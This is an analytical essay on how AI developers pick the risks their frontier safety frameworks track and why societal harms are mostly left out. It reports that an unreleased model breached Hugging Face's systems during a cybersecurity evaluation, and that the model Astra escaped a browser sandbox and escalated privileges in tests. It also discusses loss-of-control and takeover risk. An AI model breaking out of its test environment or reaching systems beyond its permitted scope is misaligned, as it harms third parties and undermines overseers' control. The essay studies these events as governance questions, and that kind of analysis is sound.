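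Changing the severity bar would not admit data workers' pay or carbon emissions, because the criteria concern only what a model can do. Developers cause these harms by building and running a model, regardless of its capabilities. A threshold based on a model's skill at laboratory work, for example, cannot show whether an annotator earned a living wage. There is a good case for covering these two harms in a separate document with different measures.

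### What a developer can test

A developer can require safeguards at a threshold only if it can tell when a model has reached it, and testing before release lets the developer put those safeguards in place before harm occurs. Without a test, staff would have no agreed way to decide whether each release met a commitment to "avoid serious effects on society".

But the measurability criterion also favours harms that someone has already researched. When companies pay biologists to design tests for weapons, the tests improve and biological risk looks more measurable. Labour risk stays off the list if nobody pays labour economists to design tests for it, and its absence then becomes a reason not to fund them. OpenAI's research categories could change this, since the company promises to invest in tests for everything in them, but it has not put any of the Partnership's societal risks there.

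The criterion can exclude even the most severe harms. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research tier because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because anyone trying to build a bomb would also need fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons. This arrangement is reasonable, but it means readers can infer little about a harm's severity from its exclusion from the tracked categories.

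Other frameworks do not require mature tests. Google tracks harmful manipulation with a threshold it calls exploratory, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers in its legal framework the same way. Both companies have published provisional thresholds for risks they cannot yet measure well. They could do the same for surveillance or labour, although a vague threshold might be easy to reinterpret when a release depended on it.

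OpenAI seems to apply the plausibility criterion unevenly. For biological weapons, it can describe a person, a task and a result. For self-improvement, it describes a rapid acceleration in AI abilities whose severely harmful consequences would be "hard-to-predict". That is a reason to worry, but the causal pathway is much less specific. It is easier to describe how a model that can do an accountant's work would lead to large losses of income among accountants than how self-improvement would lead to severe harm.

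OpenAI could reply that self-improvement would make every other danger arrive sooner and might outpace human oversight. That makes it more important than accountants' wages and probably justifies tracking it. But OpenAI would then be tracking it for its importance despite a weak pathway to harm, and would need to explain why a societal harm could not qualify the same way.

### Old harms made worse

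The net new criterion keeps companies from spending effort where it would achieve little. If anyone can already find a recipe in a library, a model that refuses to repeat it protects almost nobody. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021, before powerful chatbots, is also stricter than comparing each model with the previous one. With the previous model as the baseline, every step could seem small, and a model might reach a dangerous level without any single step adding much.

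Old kinds of harm can still pass OpenAI's "net new" test. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not previously achieve it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of perpetrator. For example, secret police read letters long before 2021, but if a model let them read every message in a country for the price of a few officers' salaries, the result could count as net new. The criterion's name can mislead critics into objecting that it might excuse a model that makes discrimination by employers, government spying or fraud much worse, because these harms are old.

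OpenAI already treats a larger volume of old cyberattacks as new. Its "High" threshold covers models that could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks, and it generally defines "High" abilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Rejecting a larger volume of fraud because fraud is old would be inconsistent with this, though fraud might still fail the tests for severity or speed.

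For misuse, Google asks more simply whether a model would lead to additional expected harm at severe scale, relative to a baseline without generative AI. An old harm that becomes much worse clearly passes this test. The hard part is estimating the baseline. With discrimination, for example, a biased model might do harm if it replaces a less biased recruiter but some good if it replaces a more biased one, and a developer that tests only the model cannot tell which has happened.

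### Slow harms and points of no return

The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable separates OpenAI's list from the Partnership's more than the other four criteria do. The argument for it is that people have time to correct a slow harm but can't recall an engineered virus once it has been released. If a model reduces wages in one occupation, its developer can publish what it knows, employers can change their plans, and governments can pay for retraining. They may do this badly, but they have a chance to learn.

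In the CIVICUS LENS interview, Machado says that some of the most serious harms accumulate slowly. He cites a warning from the UN human rights office about constant surveillance and about automated systems that repeatedly refuse people benefits. Those people may find it hard to understand or contest the decisions. He also worries about chatbots that repeatedly validate distressed users and may reinforce harmful beliefs.

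A remedy may also exist but come too late. An agency can later pay a benefit it wrongly refused, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. If OpenAI counts a harm as remediable because someone could in theory repair it, the criterion will exclude much lasting damage.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has taken the argument further by distinguishing decisive from accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, none of which would look like a catastrophe on its own. They interact and weaken a society's institutions over time, until a shock that the society might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, manipulation might erode trust in elections while insecure software and economic disruption weaken a government's ability to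 respond.

If this can happen, a developer whose framework examines each harm separately could approve every step towards disaster. Slow harms would then belong among catastrophic risks because of what they may lead to, as well as the damage they do on the way. The fifth criterion allows this, since an outcome can qualify by being irremediable even if it is slow. But someone would have to show that surveillance, for instance, could reach a point after which citizens could no longer vote out or prosecute the people who used it.

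The argument has a serious weakness as advice to one developer, because an accumulative catastrophe involves many companies, governments and models, and the crucial step may be how their effects combine. It's hard to see what threshold a tester at OpenAI could apply to one model before release. The argument better supports monitoring across society, with governments or independent researchers tracking several harms together. Developers could contribute by sharing data on how people use their models, which would not require a threshold.

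Google tracks harmful manipulation even though it expects this harm to unfold more slowly than others. It cites the slower pace and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation. Google therefore uses speed to decide how much protection a model needs, while OpenAI uses it to decide whether to track a risk at all. Google's approach is better suited to uncertainty, because a company that misjudges how fast a harm will unfold will still be looking for it.

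### Astra and the limits of testing a model

The best evidence so far for the narrow approach comes from the cybersecurity category. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote a "Critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. No OpenAI model could do this at the time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold.

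OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and with experts. While being tested on 20 recent, serious flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, the model also found two others that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

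OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls in August. Because of these results, it also delayed Astra's release and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk low enough for release. The company had identified a severe danger before it had a model capable of causing it, written down a threshold, and acted when a model reached that threshold.

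Tracking a risk this closely takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the model activity it was watching, and it paused some training for two weeks. A developer could hardly do as much for all sixteen of the Partnership's risks, but it wouldn't have to, because a fairness test or an energy meter takes far fewer resources than watching a model for signs of a cyberattack. The resources required are a good reason not to treat every harm identically, but a weaker reason to keep more harms off the list.

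Astra confirms that cyberattacks belonged on the list, but it provides no evidence about the harms that OpenAI left out. To learn whether the criteria wrongly excluded fraud or labour effects, researchers would have to look for severe damage in those areas, which OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were not designed to find.

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed a limitation of capability thresholds even within cybersecurity. Before OpenAI made its decision about Astra, another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not placed that model at the Critical level, and it later said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The model was running without those safeguards, and OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run or test in which models used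 tools.

The damage therefore depended on the model's surroundings as well as its abilities. Societal harms depend on surroundings even more. The same model can help a claimant write an appeal or help an agency reject it, and a test in English may wrongly reassure people who speak other languages. Machado cites research that found GPT-4's safeguards less reliable in languages AI developers had neglected. OpenAI now plans to revise its framework to better account for the environments its models operate in. Once it does that for cyberattacks, it will find it harder to exclude discrimination on the ground that the harm depends on context.

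## Whose advice counts when developers choose risks

Two companies can apply nearly the same criteria and still track different risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), has four criteria that closely match OpenAI's, but it does not require a risk to be measurable. Meta counts large-scale scams as a possible catastrophe, while OpenAI does not track fraud.

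Meta is worried about fraud operations in which AI picks the victims, wins their trust, runs tens of thousands of fake accounts and launders the money, at much lower cost than criminals could manage without advanced models. Read strictly, the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes losses from fraud, but Meta evidently reads it more loosely. One likely reason is that Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so its staff probably see more scams than OpenAI's do. If so, a company's risk list depends partly on what its advisers happen to know.

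### Four kinds of adviser

A company seeking advice about scams could ask at least four kinds of people. A domain expert, such as a criminologist, can explain how gangs operate and estimate how much a model would help them. An affected stakeholder, such as a victim or a victims' charity, may know about losses that nobody reports to the police and harms other than lost money. An industry peer, such as another AI developer, can share what its staff have seen criminals try. A government adviser may have police intelligence or classified information, and can explain what the law requires. One person can fill more than one role, as a union's economist does.

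All of them can also help test for a risk once the company has chosen it. The criminologist can write realistic scenarios, and a victim can judge whether a fake message would have been convincing. But someone else decides what they test. A virologist hired to find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen isn't asked whether the company should also study job losses.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may bring in outside evaluators to examine a model's abilities in the tracked categories. This testing is a strength, but it starts after the company has chosen the categories.

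Choosing risks also involves value judgements on which experts have no special authority. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people an outbreak would kill, but is not especially qualified to judge whether a thousand wrongful arrests are as bad as ten deaths. People who have been wrongfully arrested may have more to contribute on that. But sincere fear of a harm is not evidence that a model can cause it. A company that chose risks only by asking people what worried them might end up tracking whichever harms had been in the news.

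### What seven companies say about their sources

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all describe where they get advice, as do Microsoft in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). In the passages on identifying risks, none of the seven companies gives civil-society groups a defined role.

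| Company | Sources it names for identifying risks | Nearest mention of civil society or affected people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal research, academics, independent domain experts, industry bodies, governments, legal requirements | "Other stakeholders" may help to assess risks |
| Google | Internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise, external research | None among these sources |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with feedback on its risk reports from trusted outsiders | External reviewers, who must be experts in dangerous AI capabilities |
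| Meta | Internal experts, governments, external experts, the "wider AI community" | User feedback |
| Microsoft | Internal and external experts, research, red-teaming, incident monitoring | Civil society, as a partner in risk management generally |
| Amazon | Governments, domain experts, industry peers | The Partnership on AI, as a forum for companies |
| xAI | The EU's code of practice, internal expertise, external research | Community consultations, for analysing risks it has already identified |

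OpenAI widened its wording slightly in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. It added the European Commission to its sources and wrote that it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts and other stakeholders. A rights group could count as a stakeholder, but "may" doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting one, and the sentence is about assessing risks and judging safeguards. Everyone OpenAI lists as able to propose changes to the document works for the company, from its head of preparedness to its general counsel.

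Outsiders also cannot tell how much a consulted academic's advice influenced a developer's choice of risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that an internal group approves OpenAI's threat models and that OpenAI does not describe the specific methods behind them.

Google has the shortest list of sources. It says it considers a wide range of risks and, where appropriate, may engage outside bodies, including governments. Its "external research" could include a report by the Partnership on AI or a rights group. But a group whose report Google reads has no chance to correct a misreading or object when Google disregards the report.

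Anthropic provides for outside criticism in the most detail. Its risk reports must state its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, and external reviewers publish their disagreements with the reports. A reviewer could therefore say publicly that Anthropic had left out something important. But reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities, which would rule out most labour economists and civil-rights lawyers. Anthropic requires a review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, asks for one.

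Meta holds workshops where internal and, where relevant, external experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. It considers government officials essential for some risks because only they have the necessary knowledge. It also lists user feedback as an input to its threat modelling, which gives ordinary people a small, indirect part in choosing risks. "User feedback" in the usual sense would not cover people who are harmed by Meta's products but never use them, such as the targets of fake images.

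Microsoft promises to expand its collaboration with "government, industry, and civil society", but the example it gives is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Microsoft hears from a wider range of people in other work. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents and work with teenagers on healthy uses of AI, but neither is part of its process for choosing tracked capabilities.

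Amazon is the only one of the seven to name the Partnership on AI in these passages. Although Amazon helped found the Partnership, it describes both the Partnership and the Frontier Model Forum as places where AI companies meet, share findings and adopt recommendations "from other leading companies", without mentioning the rights groups and academics among the Partnership's members. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says its outside expertise comes from academic, industry and government partnerships.

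xAI, perhaps surprisingly, goes furthest on paper. Its methods for gathering information about a risk include "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" and other research into a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. But xAI lists these as options for analysing risks it has already identified, and it takes its four main risk areas from the EU's code. The wording is also a poor guide to practice: Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for safety in summer 2026.

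### Asking the public directly

In 2023, OpenAI worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, on an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans ranked risks from AI. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework late that year.

The exercise had no visible effect on the current framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI credits Meta for some of its thinking on criteria and Anthropic for the model of its capability reports, but it does not list the public as a source. Staff may have learned something without saying so, but OpenAI could easily have mentioned the exercise if it wanted to show that public opinion had shaped its list.

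A ranking was probably not the best way to inform a framework. It can show that people worry more about one risk than another, but OpenAI also has to decide which kinds of harm count and how much harm is severe. Participants could have discussed whether lost liberty should count alongside deaths and financial losses, or whether a million small losses matter as much as one large one. Ideally, they would have heard from experts first.

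A company also learns little about small groups from a sample of 1,000. If a minority makes up 1 per cent of the population, a representative sample will include about ten of its members, too few to show what most of that minority thinks. And Americans cannot speak for users in other countries. A company that wanted to know how its models affect disabled benefit claimants or data workers in Kenya would need to ask these groups separately.

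### Why METR had more influence

The nonprofit METR has shaped developers' frameworks more than any rights group has. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, the model for these frameworks. Google cites METR's work, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on a draft. The Frontier Model Forum traces the idea to late 2023, when METR published a primer on it and Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions.

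METR could help companies decide when a model had become dangerous and what to do then, which they found difficult. CDT, Data & Society and the unions mostly brought knowledge of how technology harms people and demands that companies or governments act on it. Part of the divide is therefore between nonprofits with technical expertise in AI models and nonprofits that speak for the people AI affects. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers create almost exactly this divide, because they require experience that METR's staff would have and most rights groups' staff would not.

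METR has drafted a framework that starts from a broader set of risks, so its influence alone doesn't explain the short lists. In METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example for developers to adapt, a company first reviews risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. Examples include concentrations of power and threats to free expression, economic security and the welfare of non-human beings. The company then turns to four key risks. Some of this breadth comes from the EU's code, which METR used as its main model.

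METR's example gives affected people no particular role. It points companies to regulators and AI research institutes for outside information, such as the EU AI Office and an international network of AI safety institutes. A developer could follow this advice and still drop fundamental rights from its initial list of risks without speaking to a rights group.

### Timing and borrowing

Timing can only partly explain why Anthropic's first policy differed from the Partnership on AI's guidance, and it can't explain the gap in later company frameworks. Anthropic published its first policy five weeks before the Partnership released its draft, but someone from Anthropic belonged to the Partnership's working group. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times. Google published its first framework in May 2024, seven months after the Partnership's guidance, and has revised it three times. Both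 companies could have borrowed from the Partnership in these revisions.

The companies borrowed from one another instead. GovAI found that many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Google says a wider discussion including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the British government informed its own framework. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum found "slight variations on the same core" threshold for biological risk, which is whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat.

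This is strong evidence that the companies copied the form of a framework, but weaker evidence that they copied the list of risks. Several companies may have chosen biological weapons independently because these are an obvious way to kill many people, or the companies may all have consulted the same biologists. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) is also limited as evidence of similarity, because METR took features that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared and looked for them in nine later policies. This method is good at finding what the later companies kept, but it could miss what they added.

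Companies do depart from the common list. Meta added scams, Google tracks manipulation, and Cohere and NVIDIA mention discrimination. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones. In February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy. Borrowing probably explains why most lists started out narrow, but a company that has rewritten its framework several times has chosen, at least by default, to keep its list narrow.

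### No duty to answer

A US agency making a binding rule generally has to respond to significant public comments, but a company writing its own framework does not. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, but makes no similar promise to explain why it has left a risk out. According to GovAI, Anthropic's new policy drops radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, although GovAI suggested that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A union that asks a developer to add job losses to its risk list can therefore hardly count on an explanation if the developer declines.

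A duty to reply to comments might not lengthen the lists. The US AI Safety Institute invited comments on its misuse guidance and refused a detailed request to cover discrimination. A duty to reply might have forced the institute to give better reasons, but the institute could still have refused.

Legal requirements have had a much clearer effect. Microsoft updated its framework in February 2026, after the EU finalised its code and New York and California passed their laws, and its change log lists manipulation and loss of control as new tracked capabilities. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's law, divides risk into malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI had four risk areas, including manipulation, and said it was following the EU's code. Both companies might have made these changes anyway, but both cite the rules.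 Developers have no duty to answer campaigners, which explains why campaigners hear so little back, but the evidence that this keeps the risk lists short is weak.

### Company interest

Companies have an interest in a short list, because each tracked category means more tests and more possible reasons to delay a product. They also benefit from listing future dangers rather than present ones. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Its thresholds in those areas were therefore little burden to the company at first. A threshold for discrimination or fraud might have applied immediately to products already on sale.

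Some evidence suggests that costs of this kind affect companies' judgement. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old one created a perverse incentive. Crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The same incentive would discourage a company from creating a new threshold.

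But several of the companies' choices are hard to explain by self-interest or a wish to minimize their obligations. OpenAI tracks AI that automates AI research and has set a threshold that could halt development, even though such AI could be enormously valuable to the company. OpenAI's cybersecurity category also delayed Astra. Meta's decision to track scams draws attention to a problem on its own services.

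The companies say their frameworks exist to prepare for harms nobody has dealt with before, which could also explain the preference for future dangers. The published documents are not enough to distinguish this motive from the commercial one. Internal records would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that staff had proposed a societal category and managers had rejected it because of the cost. Without such records, company interest is a plausible contributing cause with little direct evidence behind it.

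### Guidance without thresholds

The Partnership on AI wrote its guidance as general good practice, which made it hard to incorporate into a framework. Its guideline on labour-market risk, for example, leaves each developer to set the threshold. An employee drafting a framework could quickly adapt another company's sentence about novices and biological weapons, but to cover job losses they would have to decide which occupations to count, how large a loss would be severe, and how to test for it before release.

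This explanation fits the contrast with METR well, because METR's proposals were about thresholds and safeguards. It also fits the fact that the biological thresholds are very similar. Of the four explanations, this one and borrowing have the best support, and they reinforce each other because developers can borrow a written threshold much more easily than a general concern.

Yet a developer can list a risk before setting thresholds for it. Microsoft has four detailed levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none for loss of control or manipulation, which it added in 2026 after the law changed. For these two risks, it says only that it is researching how to evaluate models and how much risk to accept. It could list labour effects in the same way.

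Groups that want a longer list could also draft some of the thresholds themselves. A union might propose that a developer must act when a model can do most of the paid tasks in an occupation with a million workers, for less than the workers are paid. Economists would find faults in this threshold, and companies might still reject it. But the companies would then be arguing about a specific proposal, as they did with METR, and could no longer object that nobody had told them what to measure.

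## The claim that other company policies cover the remaining harms

A developer could reject a union's proposed threshold by arguing that job losses belong in a different document. Anthropic says catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". A usage policy sets rules for how customers may use a model. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and it has moved persuasion out of its framework and into its other policies.

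According to the division-of-labour argument, a framework can stay short because other company policies deal with the remaining harms. This is probably the developers' best defence of a short list, since a company does not need to put all its safety work in one document. The argument holds only if the other policies exist, cover the harms that the framework leaves out, and bind the company about as firmly as the framework does.

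The argument needs some version of the third premise to show that leaving discrimination out of the framework makes no difference. Without one, it shows only that Anthropic gives discrimination some attention, which few critics would deny. The premise may look too demanding as stated, because nobody expects the same precautions against rude chatbot replies as against a pandemic, and Anthropic claims only that its other work addresses these concerns.

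### What usage policies forbid

The policies exist, and in 2024 some of them were very broad. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 usage policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. The researchers read each document line by line, recorded every risk it mentioned, and sorted the resulting 314 risks into 45 categories.

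Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each covered more than 70 per cent of the 45 categories, while the EU's and China's rules each covered 23. All the companies prohibited harassment and violations of privacy. Developers therefore at least prohibit harms beyond weapons and hacking.

But coverage varied widely between companies. Google's policies addressed only two or three of the categories of societal risk, and Mistral's addressed none, relying instead on a general ban on illegal content. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity. No company had a rule against "disempowering workers", the researchers' term for undermining workers' rights, making jobs worse, encouraging excessive surveillance of staff and causing harmful disruption to employment. President Biden's executive order on AI, then in force, had warned against all four.

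Companies often rewrite these policies, so the 2024 figures may be out of date. The researchers also warned that a policy covering many harms does not show how much the company does to prevent them. They left frontier safety frameworks out of the comparison because they wanted to study what companies legally prohibit.

A longer list of forbidden uses would not fix a more basic problem, that a usage policy restricts only the customer. This works for harms caused by breaking rules, such as fraud or harassment, because the developer can close the offender's account. But unintended discrimination by an employer's screening tool may break no rule, and job losses often come from customers using the product as its developer intended. Nor can rules for users raise an annotator's pay or cut the electricity used in training. For these harms, a developer has to rely on its research and testing.

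### What companies measure and publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for such testing in 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They also examined 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers, and interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A score of 0 meant no mention of evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results.

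Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the two groups were assembled. The team searched for outside evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so these were likely to score well. A developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders do much of the detailed published work, but it is a poor measure of how much more careful they are.

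The scores for individual companies are more useful here:

| Subject | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
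| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

All four companies reported something about bias, but Anthropic's release reports contained nothing on environmental costs or on the people who label data and moderate content. Across all 186 reports, only 8 per cent mentioned that labour. Outside researchers can test a finished model for bias, but they usually cannot find out what a contractor paid its annotators unless the developer publishes it.

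The scores are unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because Reuel and colleagues left out effects that depend on how people use a model, including effects on the labour market, which Anthropic has published research on. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya's report for the Partnership on AI, describes Anthropic's publications on how people use Claude, including its Economic Index, as an early example for others to build on. Anthropic's claim about its societal-impacts research is therefore true of jobs, but much harder to support for energy use or data workers.

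Reporting on some subjects has also declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The first figure covers only four models, from a different mix of companies, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reports by the same developers became less detailed over time. Meta gave strong accounts of bias testing for its early Llama models but only vague ones for its latest. The trend for bias is less steady than for environmental costs, since the average score for bias rose again in the last quarter they studied.

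The interviews suggest some reasons. One person at a company said social-impact evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said bias gets reasonable consideration but, in the current political climate, is "something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. The interviewees quoted here are few and anonymous, and readers cannot tell which companies they work for. But their account fits the scores, because developers once reported environmental impact in detail and so evidently know how to.

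A company with a low reporting score might still test thoroughly for bias and keep the results private. Reuel and colleagues measured what developers disclosed and did not judge the quality of the tests. But outsiders cannot see most of this work, so they would have to take it on trust to accept the division-of-labour argument.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a different method. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about itself and its main model. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time, and each company could then dispute its result. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

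The topics companies were most secretive about included how people use their models and what effects follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the index's 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, a category that includes energy, carbon and water use, and the pay and protection of data workers. Companies did best on the part that includes usage policies. They seem more willing to publish their rules than evidence of what happens under them.

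The average had been 58 in 2024. Much of the fall, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* emphasizes, may come from a harder test, since the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. A few companies did disclose less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, published its training energy and carbon figures in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies agreed to prepare a report for the index, down from 14, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves.

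Companies can also describe their practices through the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs at the G7's request. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. The OECD revised the form in 2026, and several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each describes it. One of the form's seven themes is "advancing human and global interests", under which companies could describe societal harms that frontier safety frameworks omit.

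These reports are useful evidence that a policy exists but weaker evidence that it works, because reporting is voluntary and each organisation describes itself. Readers can also infer little about the largest developers from the number of reports, since the OECD designed the new form partly to attract smaller firms and companies that use or adapt other people's models.

### Whether frameworks explain what they leave out

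If other policies cover the excluded harms, a company could easily state in its framework which policy covers which harm. The research organisation SaferAI checked for explanations of this kind when it graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment of each criterion and others reviewed it.

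Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Two of the scored criteria directly concern the choice of risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on covering known risks, with 63 and 43 per cent. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent on justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but SaferAI found that neither explains why the risks it leaves out do not meet them.

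For its coverage score, SaferAI looked mainly for four subjects: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Under these criteria, a framework could score well without mentioning discrimination, surveillance or jobs, and the study doesn't establish whether frameworks should cover those harms.

The score for exclusions is more relevant, though it involves considerable judgement. Cohere was among the companies that scored 10 per cent or below, even though it explains that it leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because the research on them is immature. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, did comparatively well. The study also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

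A more important limit is that SaferAI read only the frameworks, so a company with an excellent bias programme described elsewhere would get no credit for it. The low scores therefore do not refute the division-of-labour argument, but they do show that most companies had not made it properly in their frameworks, where readers would look for it. Anthropic's current policy at least names two places where the company deals with other harms, but it does not specify which of them covers discrimination, or whether either covers the environment.

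Bengio and colleagues handled a similar choice better when they narrowed their 2026 scientific review. They listed the subjects they had dropped and named a United Nations scientific panel as one of the bodies that consider such broader concerns, so readers can check whether it does. Developers could add a similar list to their frameworks in an afternoon, with a link to the relevant policy and test results for each excluded harm.

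### A biological weapon and a biased model

The third premise is easiest to test by following two harms through one company. Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that might help people make a known biological weapon, and might also mark down women when employers use it to screen job applications. Its framework covers only the first problem:

| Step | Help with a biological weapon | Bias against job applicants |
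|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | None in the framework |
| Test before release | An assessment against the threshold, with no fixed set of tests | Some bias testing, which release reports describe briefly |
| Named decision-maker | A senior risk role, which the 2025 version described in detail | Nobody under the framework |
| Published result | A public risk report, with some redactions | Whatever the company chooses to report |
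| Power to delay release | A promise to maintain set safeguards, without an unconditional promise to pause | None under the framework |

Both harms may be tested, and the bias test may be more precise, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. The larger difference is in the guidance staff have after the test. For the weapon, the framework describes a level of danger to compare the result with and a set of protections to maintain, including filters that block dangerous exchanges. It does not define how much bias is too much or specify what to do about it.

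The usage policy could apply to both biological weapons and discrimination, but it is better backed when the harm is also in the framework. For biological weapons, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that its safeguards keep individuals and small teams from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require blocking dangerous answers or quickly catching people who break the usage policy, and showing convincingly that users cannot reliably get round these measures. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The framework includes no similar standard for the rules on discrimination.

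Outsiders can't easily check how well companies enforce their other policies. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers who run their own models monitor for violations, but found little evidence that they share summaries of what they discover. Without those summaries, it is hard to tell whether a policy against discriminatory uses leads to thousands of closed accounts a year or to none.

The law adds to the difference. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, so the fine may not apply to every promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, an employer that rejects women because of a biased model may be breaking civil rights law, which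 has much stronger penalties than any voluntary framework. This supports the developers' position, but it concerns what the law covers rather than what company policies cover. It also puts most of the pressure on the employer, who may know less about the model's faults than its developer does.

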